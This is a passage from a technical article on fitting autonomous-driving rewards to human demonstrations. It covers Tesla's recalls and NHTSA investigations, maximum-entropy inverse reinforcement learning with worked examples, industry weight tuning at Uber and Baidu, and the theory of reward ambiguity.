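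So someone has to sort the takeovers, for example by accepting a correction as a negative example only if the car was about to break a rule or come too close to something. Yang and colleagues also note that developers mostly use takeovers as a fixed batch for a single stage of training. The policy then changes and makes new mistakes that the batch doesn't contain.

### Programmed rolling stops and unexplained red lights

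Tesla's "rolling stop" is a bad human driving habit that was designed into the car rather than learned. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, engineers designed the function and released it in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. Three of the conditions were that the driver had enabled the function in the settings, the car had detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

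Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars because their software let them roll through stop signs. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Tesla could easily remove it with a software update because it was a separate piece of the program. If a planner had learned to roll through stop signs from its training data, there would be no separate function to remove. Engineers would have to change the data or the reward, or add a rule that overrides the planner.

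In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could fail to stop completely, drive straight on from a turn-only lane and disregard speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Many human drivers do the same, but this doesn't establish that the software learned these faults from them.

The largest investigation began in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The two main types are entering a junction on a red light and moving into an opposing lane. Calculating an incident rate would also require the distance driven.

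Some details count against copied habits as the explanation. At least some of the cars that crashed after a red light seem to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red, which few people do habitually. Several incidents also happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests that something there confused the system. A car that mistakes a red light for a green one has a perception problem, and changing its reward or demonstrations would not fix that directly.

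In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could separate these explanations (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*). Tesla had to report, for each crash, how the system had classified the signal, whether that classification was correct, and what the system had planned to do. If the system identified a red light correctly but still planned to go, the fault lies in planning. Even then, someone would have to examine the training data to find out whether human driving was the source. Tesla's answer was due in January 2026. Electrek reported in March that the investigation was still running, and the cause is not publicly known.

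It is also not known whether the cars learned the fault from human drivers in two more recent cases. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was engaged. In October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), the regulator began evaluating a petition about some 1,000 of Tesla's driverless taxis. The cars may have learned to speed past schools from people who do so, or they may equally have failed to recognise an active school zone. The same outlet reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found that FSD often misreads speed limits.

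### Speeding as an option

Programmed choices are harder to separate from learned behaviour for speed in general. American drivers can pick a mode, from Sloth to Mad Max, and the car can exceed the limit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* explains that European cars instead have Speed Offset, which allows speeds above the limit, and Contextual Max Speed, which adapts to the flow of traffic. Tesla designed both functions deliberately. But a network that imitates people may also favour the speed of the cars around it, and it is unclear from Tesla's description how much of the car's speed comes from these functions and how much from imitation.

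Tesla's case for contextual speed is that the car should match the surrounding traffic. This makes drivers' shared habits the standard, so driving no faster than the median car is evidence of safe speed only if the median driver's speed is safe. Matching traffic does have some merit, since a car that drives much more slowly than the rest invites others to tailgate and overtake it. Tesla also reports that, depending on the type of road, FSD has 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, although the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic density.

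Regulators have so far dealt with this by setting a numerical limit on speeding. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which FSD may exceed European speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, FSD's highest permitted speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h, however fast the drivers in the training data drove. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had asked the EU to reject two of the speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

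## Fitting reward weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

After choosing which drives to learn from, engineers look for reward weights that would make those drives sensible choices. Suppose a driver who comes up behind a slower car follows closely (B) instead of hanging back (A) or braking late (C). Many sets of weights give B the highest reward of the three. Setting every weight to zero also fits, because all three then get zero reward and B is as good as the others. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore needs a way to choose among the weights that fit, and driving research has mostly used maximum entropy.

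The problem comes from control engineering, where Kalman posed it in 1964 and solved a simple case with one input, according to a lecture from McGill University (2024). In 2000 Ng and Russell restated it for Markov decision processes, the standard model in RL, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They also noted that the reward is ambiguous.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to copy an expert without knowing the expert's true weights. They used driving as their example of a task people can do well without being able to write down its reward. If reward is a weighted sum of features, two drivers with the same average feature values earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A car that matches a driver's average delay, gap shortfall and discomfort is therefore neither better nor worse than that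 driver by the driver's own standard. In a driving simulator, the method copied several styles, including one in which the demonstrator tried to hit other cars.

Different distributions over trajectories can have the same feature averages. An average gap shortfall of 1 could come from a driver who always follows closely, or from one who hangs back half the time and brakes late the other half. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the most spread-out distribution that matches the averages, so that the model contains no preference beyond what matching them requires.

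### From average features to probabilities

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The task is to find the probability P(τ) of each trajectory τ that maximises

$$H = -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\ln P(\tau)$$

under two conditions. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average of each feature *f*ᵢ must equal its average in the demonstrations, written *f̄*ᵢ. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each condition, here *w*ᵢ for each feature and *μ* for the total, and maximise

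$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) \;-\; \sum_i w_i\Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f_i(\tau) - \bar f_i\Big) \;-\; \mu\Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

$$\ln P(\tau) = -\sum_i w_i f_i(\tau) - 1 - \mu$$

The sum on the right is the cost C(τ), and the other terms are the same for every trajectory. The result is therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-C(\tau')}$$

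The multipliers are the weights of the cost. The partition function Z is the sum of the exponential terms of all available trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and one extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely.

With every weight at 1, the costs of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3. Their exponential terms are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.050, so Z is 0.553. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.

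### Fitting the weights step by step

The fit looks for the weights that make the recorded driving as probable as possible. For one demonstration τ_D, the logarithm of its probability is −C(τ_D) − ln Z. Raising *w*ᵢ increases C(τ_D) by the demonstrated value of feature *i*, and lowers ln Z by the average value that the model expects. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(\tau_D)}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f_i(\tau) - f_i(\tau_D)$$

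This is the expected feature minus the demonstrated one. If the model expects more delay than the driver accepted, delay should cost more. If the driver accepted a shorter gap than the model expects, the gap should count for less. (Papers that write reward instead of cost have the opposite sign.)

Suppose the driver chose B, whose features are 0 for delay, 1 for gap shortfall and 0 for discomfort. With every weight at 1, the model's expected feature values are 0.489, 0.845 and 0.090. Subtracting B's features gives the gradient, (0.489, −0.155, 0.090), and a step of size 1 adds it to the weights.

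| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on delay | 1 | 1.489 |
| Weight on gap shortfall | 1 | 0.845 |
| Weight on discomfort | 1 | 1.090 |
| P(A), hangs back | 0.245 | 0.094 |
| P(B), follows closely | 0.665 | 0.792 |
| P(C), brakes late | 0.090 | 0.114 |

B has become more likely, as intended, and close following now carries a smaller penalty, even if the driver did it only out of habit. C has also become more likely, although nobody drove it. Its gap shortfall is twice B's, so the lower gap weight reduces its penalty by more than the higher discomfort weight increases it.

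Later steps partly correct this. In this example, each step changes the gap weight by P(C) − P(A), so the weight starts to rise again once C is more likely than A. The second step takes it to 0.866.

That correction depends on C being among the candidates. If the list contained only A and B, the gap weight would fall at every step and become negative after roughly 80 steps. The planner would then receive a reward for following too closely, because no candidate was worse than the driver's choice in that respect.

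With many recordings, the full procedure is as follows:

1. For each recorded scene, generate candidate trajectories from the same starting point and compute their features.
2. Use the current weights to compute each candidate's cost and probability.
3. Average the candidates' features using those probabilities, and subtract the features of the recorded drive.
4. Average the differences over all scenes, add a small multiple of the result to the weights, and return to the second step.

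If the candidates don't depend on the weights, the first step needs to run only once. If the cost is also linear in the weights, the log-probability has no local maxima below the global maximum where the fit could get stuck.

The score that the fit maximises may have no peak, however, if every recorded driver chose B. Huang and colleagues keep the weights from growing without limit by subtracting a penalty from the score, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. For the single demonstration of B, λ = 0.01 gives weights of about (2.33, 0.96, 2.13) and a probability of 0.93 for B. With λ = 0.1, the weights are about (1.11, 0.38, 0.94) and the probability is 0.70. The planner would choose B in both cases, but the ratio of the gap weight to the delay weight differs, which could change its choice in another scene.

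An L1 penalty, which is on the absolute size of the weights, tends to push unimportant weights to zero. Ziebart and colleagues justify it statistically as equivalent to allowing for uncertainty in the measured feature averages. Either kind of penalty depends on the numerical size of the weights, which changes with the features' units, so measuring a gap in centimetres instead of metres would change the fit. Huang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature by its largest value in the data.

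### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to the routes that drivers choose, an easier problem than how a car should move within its lane. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns.

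A route is a sequence of separate choices at junctions, so a computer can calculate Z without listing every route. It works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponential terms segment by segment, then works forwards to find how often a driver would be expected to use each road under the model. To save time, the researchers also limited the fit to a smaller class of reasonably good routes.

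The weights were fitted on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always took the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, against 43.1% for the fastest route. An earlier IRL method that gave probabilities to individual turns came closer to the maximum-entropy model, with 77.7% and 50.8% on the same two measures.

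The method that scored individual turns could give equally good routes different probabilities, a flaw that also matters for driving. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. A model that treats the first turn as a choice between two equally good roads gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each route gets one third.

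### Approximating Z for a moving car

A car can brake or steer by any amount at any moment, so there are infinitely many possible trajectories and Z cannot be computed exactly. Researchers have approximated it by sampling trajectories, reusing the planner's own candidate trajectories, or considering only a small part of the trajectory space.

Huang and colleagues sample about 30 five-second trajectories per scene. The target speeds range from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it in 1 m/s steps, and the researchers combine each speed with staying in the lane or moving to a neighbouring one. Smooth polynomial curves connect the car's current state to each target. These curves cannot reproduce the small jerks in real driving, so the researchers also replace each recorded drive with a smooth curve between its start and end. This makes the recorded drives comparable with the sampled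 trajectories, but it discards some of the evidence about how smoothly people drive.

Each candidate also needs a forecast of what the other cars would do. In a recording, the car behind responded to what the driver really did, so if a candidate brakes harder and that car keeps to its recorded path, the two may collide in the simulation, although a real driver would have slowed down. Huang and colleagues therefore let surrounding cars brake when a candidate gets in their way. When they switched these reactions off, the fit to the training data improved slightly, but predictions using a reward shared by all drivers missed the real end positions in the test scenes by 3.17 metres instead of 2.68. They attribute the larger error to a distorted Z, since traffic that doesn't react makes some reasonable candidates look dangerous.

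In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) replaced such braking rules with a neural network that predicts how other road users will respond to each candidate. They then scored the candidates using maximum-entropy IRL. Predicting responses to each candidate improved both the predictions and the plans compared with using the same prediction for every candidate.

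*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses a more elaborate sampler. It finds paths that avoid obstacles, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and adds a range of speeds. Where two cars approach the same point, it samples separately for yielding and for going first. Wu and colleagues also correct for uneven sampling. If the sampler produces a hundred nearly identical gentle trajectories and one brisk one, the gentle kind dominates Z only because of how the sampler works. To correct this, they divide the range of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. This raised the probability of the real drives in both data sets, but brought the predicted path closer to the real one in only one.

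A planner that already generates thousands of candidates can supply the samples. Rosbach and colleagues compute Z by summing over the roughly 4,000 trajectories that Volkswagen's planner evaluates in each cycle. They represent the human's drive by the closest candidate and leave out cycles in which no candidate is close enough. The fit therefore compares options that the planner could choose. But the planner uses its current weights to discard weak candidates during the search, so poor starting weights also affect which candidates remain for the fit. With an expert's weights, the closest candidates were 7% nearer to the human's drive than with random weights.

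Two approximations reduce computation by examining far fewer alternatives. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) that finds the best trajectory under the current weights and uses it in place of all the others. In the running example, that trajectory is B when every weight is 1. The driver also chose B, so the difference in features is zero and the fit stops immediately, without considering how clearly B is preferred over the alternatives.

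The other method, by Levine and Koltun (2012), approximates the reward around the demonstration with a quadratic, so Z can be calculated directly from a formula. This suits a driver who makes small errors around the best option. It works less well at a junction where both yielding and going first are reasonable, because a quadratic fitted around one gives little information about the other. Wu and colleagues also found the calculation sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features.

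### Comparing the approximations

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on recordings of American roundabouts. They used 80 of 113 drives without interaction for training, and 150 of 233 pairs of cars in which one car was merging and the other was already in the roundabout. They then tried the fitted rewards on roads with a different layout. The errors below are average distances in metres between the predicted and real trajectories.

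| Method | No interaction, same road | No interaction, new road | Interaction, same road | Interaction, new road | Fitting time, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates (Wu and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 minutes |
| Best trajectory only (Kuderer and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 30 hours |
| Local approximation (Levine and Koltun) | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1 hour |
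| Neural reward and policy | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 minutes |

Sampling did best throughout, but on the familiar road without interaction it beat the local approximation by only 2 centimetres. Its clearest advantages were in interactive traffic and in speed. It also gave the real drives a higher probability than the other methods did, but this comparison is less fair because the researchers calculated every method's probabilities over candidates from their own sampler.

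The fitted weights are harder to interpret than the errors. In the interactive scenes, forward acceleration had a weight of 1, while two features for closeness to the other car had weights of 0.007 and 0.022. Wu and colleagues conclude that people care more about acceleration. But their sampler had already removed trajectories that would hit something, so the fit mostly compared safe trajectories. The small weights on closeness are therefore compatible with drivers caring a great deal about not crashing.

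Huang and colleagues included candidate trajectories that crash, but they fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand because this gave a more accurate model than learning it. Ordinary recordings contain hardly any crashes, so the collision feature is effectively zero in the demonstrations. As long as any candidate crashes, each training step makes the collision weight more negative, and only the penalty on large weights stops this. Such data can show that drivers avoid crashes, but not how much delay they would accept to make one slightly less likely.

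### Linear and neural rewards

All the rewards fitted so far, apart from the neural one in the table, are weighted sums of features that a person chose. An engineer can read such a reward, see that its penalty for short gaps is too small, and change the weight. Fitting it also takes little data. But each feature has the same weight in every situation, so the reward cannot represent a driver who tolerates short gaps in a traffic jam but not at 120 km/h unless somebody adds a feature for that.

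A neural network can learn such combinations. The probability model stays the same, with the network's output replacing the weighted sum. Fitting adjusts the network to lower the cost of the demonstrated trajectory and raise the costs of the candidates in proportion to their current probabilities. But the cost is no longer defined by a few weights that can be inspected, and the log-probability may have several peaks.

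The neural method in Wu and colleagues' comparison learned its own features from raw trajectories and had an error of almost 47 metres on the new road. They note that 80 drives are too few for such a network and that noise in the recordings may have increased the error. This result is weak evidence against neural rewards trained on large datasets. Motional had far more data for TreeIRL, and its earlier planner, DriveIRL, combined a learned score with a fixed safety filter.

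Engineers can also feed hand-chosen features into a small network, as Baidu did for the speed planner described below. The network can then learn how speed and distance interact, while the engineers still decide what information it receives.

### How close the fitted planners come to human driving

Rosbach and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with hand tuning. Their features include acceleration, jerk, distance from the lane centre and the difference from a target speed. Fitting from random initial weights moved the planner's chosen trajectories 73% closer to the human's on straight roads and 43% closer on curves. Starting from an expert's hand-tuned weights, the gains were 22% and 4%. The gains from random weights are larger mainly because those weights are so poor, but they also show that the method can work without an expert's first guess.

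The planner's distance from the human's trajectory also varied less from one planning cycle to the next, even where the average distance barely improved. The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights, because the expert had tuned one reward for driving in general, whereas the researchers fitted separate rewards for straight roads and for curves. The test covered only 944 planning cycles on the straight road and 369 on the curves, and the planner replans many times in a single drive.

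Huang and colleagues tested whether drivers need separate rewards. They chose 100 cars from a motorway recording, half of which changed lanes, and split each car's drive into 50 five-second segments. They used 35 of each driver's segments for fitting and 15 for testing. For each test segment, they took the three most probable candidate trajectories and measured the distance from the driver's actual final position to the nearest of the three endpoints.

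| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

Part of the gap arises because the learned models could output three trajectories and were scored on the best one, while the last two models output only one.

The measured advantage of separate rewards may also be too large. Each car was in view for only about 50 to 70 seconds, so its 50 five-second segments must overlap heavily. A test segment usually shares several seconds with segments used to fit the same driver's reward. This makes the test closer to filling in gaps in a drive than to predicting how that person would drive on another day.

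Separate rewards were also more sensitive to errors in predicting other cars' movements. The figures above use the surrounding cars' actual movements, which a planner on the road cannot know in advance. When Huang and colleagues replaced these with forecasts from simple driving rules, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres with separate rewards, but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres with the shared reward. This reduced the advantage of separate rewards by about a third.

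None of these errors measures safety, since a planner that copied the recorded drivers' short gaps perfectly would have no error at all.

### Weight tuning at Uber and Baidu

Companies became interested in the same problem because their cost functions had grown too large to tune by hand. *Automatic Tuning of Autonomous Vehicle Cost Functions Based on Human Driving Data* (Kazemi, Panikulam et al., 2018), a patent application by Uber, describes cost functions that may have hundreds of features and adjustable numbers. These numbers include weights and also thresholds, such as the distance from a lane boundary at which the cost starts to rise.

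Uber's system replays the sensor data from a human drive and lets the planner decide what it would have done. It then calculates the cost of both plans and adjusts the numbers until the human's plan is cheaper. The required difference grows with the dissimilarity *d* between the two plans:

$$C(\text{human}) + d \le C(\text{planner})$$

A plan that is nearly the same as the human's can therefore receive nearly the same reward, while a very different one must receive a much lower reward. The system allows some violations but penalizes them, because no set of weights satisfies the condition in every recording.

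This is maximum-margin planning, an alternative to maximum entropy that uses neither probabilities nor Z. In the running example, suppose the required difference is 1 for both A and C. With every weight at 1, B's cost is already 1 lower than A's and 2 lower than C's, so the weights need no correction. Maximum entropy would still change them to make B more probable. Ziebart and colleagues object that the margin method has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative, which is common when drivers are inconsistent.

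Kazemi and colleagues also suggest selecting "gold-standard" drives by passenger feedback, the driver's reputation, or automatic counts of jerks and heavy braking. These criteria would remove rough drivers more reliably than smooth drivers who speed. The application also proposes separate tunings for different cities, such as Pittsburgh and Phoenix, and for sporty and cautious styles. A patent application shows what a company wanted to protect, but it is not evidence that Uber's cars drove this way.

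Baidu published test results for its system. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) tuned the part of Baidu's planner that sets the car's speed along a chosen path, in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the planner, which dozens of the company's cars were using at the time.

For each recorded scene, the tuning system generates random trajectories and trains a reward that ranks the human's trajectory above them. This avoids searching for the best trajectory each time the reward changes, the step that makes other IRL methods slow. The reward is a small neural network with 21 input features and 15 hidden units. The system applies the same network at 18 moments over eight seconds and learns a weight for each moment.

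Comparing trajectories only within a scene is important. Human and random trajectories are both fast on a motorway and slow in a traffic jam, so if the training mixed the two scenes, the learned reward could reflect differences between roads instead of between good and bad driving. Baidu tested this by training a second network to tell human trajectories from random ones without regard to the scene.

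More than 1,000 hours of expert driving yielded 718 million frames and 2.8 billion random trajectories for training. In over 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, the planner avoided every collision with both rewards. Forward acceleration stayed within the chosen limit 99.3% of the time with the ranking method and 86.8% with the second network. For forward jerk, the figures were 97.8% and 71.2%, while sideways motion hardly differed between the two.

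Comparing within scenes made the ride much smoother. Neither reward led to a collision in simulation, so the simulation was too easy to separate them on safety. Baidu did not compare either learned reward with its engineers' hand-tuned weights, so it is unclear how much the automatic tuning improved on them. The company reported good performance over more than 25,000 miles of road driving between April and July 2018, but gave no figures for it.

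### What "IRL" means in recent driving research

TreeIRL still uses IRL in its original sense, learning its score from expert driving. Much recent work gets its reward from other sources. In a 2026 survey of methods for improving driving networks after imitation learning, Yang and colleagues describe rewards from benchmark rules, learned critics, vision-language models and human preferences. They note that benchmark rules take little compute and are reproducible, but often don't measure whether a lane change is natural or whether a car yields at the right time.

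*IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that produces a trajectory from camera images and includes a vision-language model. Its reward comes from a second network, which is trained to predict the scores that a rule-based simulator gives to trajectories for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress, comfort and other criteria. The weights for combining these scores come from the NAVSIM benchmark. The paper calls this inverse reinforcement learning. The name can be misleading because the method does not infer what human drivers wanted, although their drives help supply the trajectories that the simulator scores.

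A network that quickly predicts a slow simulator's hand-written scores is useful because RL needs a reward for a very large number of trajectories. But its predictions have any faults of the hand-written scores, plus the network's own errors. Such a network should not count as evidence that a reward learned from people improves driving.

RL with this reward raised the driving network's total benchmark score only from 74.4 to 74.9, but the component scores changed more. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and the score for staying in the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 91.3.

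One possible cause is how Jiang and colleagues combine the predicted scores. The benchmark multiplies the total by the collision score, so a serious collision reduces the total to zero. The training reward adds the scores instead, so extra progress can make up for a collision.

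## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even a perfect fit may not settle the weights. Behind the slower car, with a weight of 1 on each of delay, gap shortfall and discomfort, hanging back (A) costs 2, following closely (B) costs 1 and braking late (C) costs 3. With weights of 1.5, 2 and 0, they cost 3, 2 and 4. Every cost has gone up by 1, so the differences are the same, and the maximum-entropy model gives A, B and C the same probabilities as before: 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. In fact this is true of every set of weights of the form

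$$(1 + t,\; 1 + 2t,\; 1 - 2t)$$

because the costs are then 2 + 2*t*, 1 + 2*t* and 3 + 2*t*. If drivers choose A, B and C in these proportions, a million recordings of the scene contain no information about *t*. This is reward ambiguity: different rewards explain the same data equally well.

The problem arises when the planner is used in another scene. Suppose it has two candidates there, D and E. In D the car brakes firmly to open a gap, which gives a delay of 1, a discomfort of 1 and no gap shortfall. In E it follows closely, which gives a gap shortfall of 1 and no delay or discomfort.

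| Weights | Cost of D | Cost of E | The planner drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | E |
| (1.5, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | D |

D has a cost of 2 − *t* and E has a cost of 1 + 2*t*, so the planner chooses E when *t* is below 1/3 and D when it is above. A wrong *t* does no harm as long as the car only meets scenes like the first, but it can do harm in new kinds of scenes, and the fit to the old recordings does not reveal the error.

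The fitting software still returns one set of weights, so something other than the demonstrated driving must determine *t*, often the penalty on large weights. A very weak penalty on the squared weights leads to *t* = −1/9, or weights of about (0.89, 0.78, 1.22). A very weak L1 penalty leads to *t* = −1/2, or weights of (0.5, 0, 2), under which following too closely does not lower the reward.

Without a penalty, the result of the fit depends on the starting weights wherever the data are uninformative. The quantity delay + 2 × gap shortfall − 2 × discomfort equals 2 for A, B and C, so no comparison among them can move the weights in that direction. A fit that starts from an expert's hand-tuned weights, like one by Rosbach and colleagues, therefore keeps the expert's guess in such directions. That may be a sensible default, but part of the learned reward is still hand-written.

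Recording the second scene would determine *t* in this example. If half the drivers choose D, then D and E have the same reward and *t* is 1/3, with a standard error of about 0.07 after 100 recordings.

### Ambiguity that more recordings don't remove

Some ambiguity remains however much data is collected. The simplest example is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, as do all-zero weights. In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This choice is a convention, and the driver's real reward may be a different one.

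Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall a result from 1999: take any function Φ of the state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward one step later counts. The best policy stays the same whatever the road is like. Suppose Φ is 5 in the right-hand lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ close to 1. The car gains about 5 points for entering that lane and loses 5 for leaving it, so over a long drive the points cancel. Someone reading the reward might conclude that the driver loves the right-hand lane.

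The shaping terms cancel only over a long drive. For a planner that scores just the next five seconds, they sum to Φ at the end of that window minus Φ at the start (ignoring the discount). The planner's candidates share a starting point but may end in different lanes, so the 5 points favour those that end in the right-hand lane. Two rewards that are equivalent over a whole journey can therefore lead a short-sighted planner to behave differently.

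Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open for a driver who is noisily optimal over a long future. They assume the analyst already knows the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state, how actions change the state, the discount factor and the noise level λ. Even then, one can pick any function *v* and find exactly one reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

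that produces the observed policy, with *v*(*s*) as the long-run value of being in *s*. (*T* is the probability of reaching *s′*.) With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 4,000, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and 1,000 numbers remain free.

Demonstrations leave the reward undetermined because a choice reflects both what an action brings now and where it leads. For example, a driver who stays well behind the car ahead may prefer a long gap or may want room to overtake.

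Cao and colleagues also show that if two drivers have the same reward but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different dynamics (a dry road and an icy one, say), their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this fails when shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward, because the data can't be used to distinguish the old reward from the new one. A deadline can replace the second environment if the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows the terminal value. The way choices change as the deadline approaches can then reveal the rest of the reward.

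These theorems assume that the drivers in both environments share exactly the same reward, which may not be true of drivers on an icy road and drivers on a dry one. Also, when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities become large errors in the reward, so two motorways in the same country are probably a poor choice.

Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves with the ambiguity that each use of the reward can tolerate. Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward makes no difference, since the planner only ranks trajectories. Uncertainty about *t* matters for choosing between D and E, but not for choosing among A, B and C.

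### Values or mistakes

So far the drivers have chosen well by their own standards, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what is left without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a decision procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, and they show that any reward fits any behaviour if one may choose the procedure freely. Here are four explanations of a driver who always follows closely:

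| What the driver values | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Following closely | Takes the best option |
| Hanging back | Takes the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows closely regardless |
| A two-second gap | Takes the best option, but mistakes one second for two |

All four predict the same recordings. Recording the person on more roads and in more kinds of weather need not help tell them apart, because the argument holds even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

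Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The first three explanations are very simple by this measure, because a short program can build each of them directly from the record of what the driver does. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the procedure adds almost nothing to the program. The fourth explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include how badly the driver misjudges gaps, and when. This claim about the fourth explanation is a conjecture that they support with informal arguments, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

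The argument seems right, but it applies only if we assume nothing about people, and carmakers don't have to work that way. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about people would be enough. For driving, it is easy to assume that people don't aim for the worst option and that they want to arrive without crashing. These assumptions rule out the second and third rows.

It doesn't separate the first row from the fourth, which is the distinction an engineer needs. Basu and colleagues found that people often misjudge their own driving, so the fourth row is plausible. Evidence for or against it has to come from outside the recordings, for instance from asking drivers how long a gap they think they leave.

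### How wrong the driver model can be

The practical reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a roughly right model of drivers gives a roughly right reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) tested this claim in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and first found a counterexample. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Real drivers don't behave this way, since they would have to be far more likely to brake at 2.137 m/s² than at 2.136.

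Under a smoothness condition the news is better. If the log-probability of each action curves downwards in every direction as the weights change, with a curvature of at least *c*, then on average

$$\lVert \tilde w - w^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here *w̃* is the inferred set of weights, *w*\* is the true set, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour in the states people visit. Halving the error in the driver model halves the bound.

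Hong and colleagues then used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander to simulate people who were short-sighted, held false beliefs about how the world responds, or were still learning. They also collected landings from 10 real people, who tended to crash short of the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In every case the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour, with no sudden jumps.

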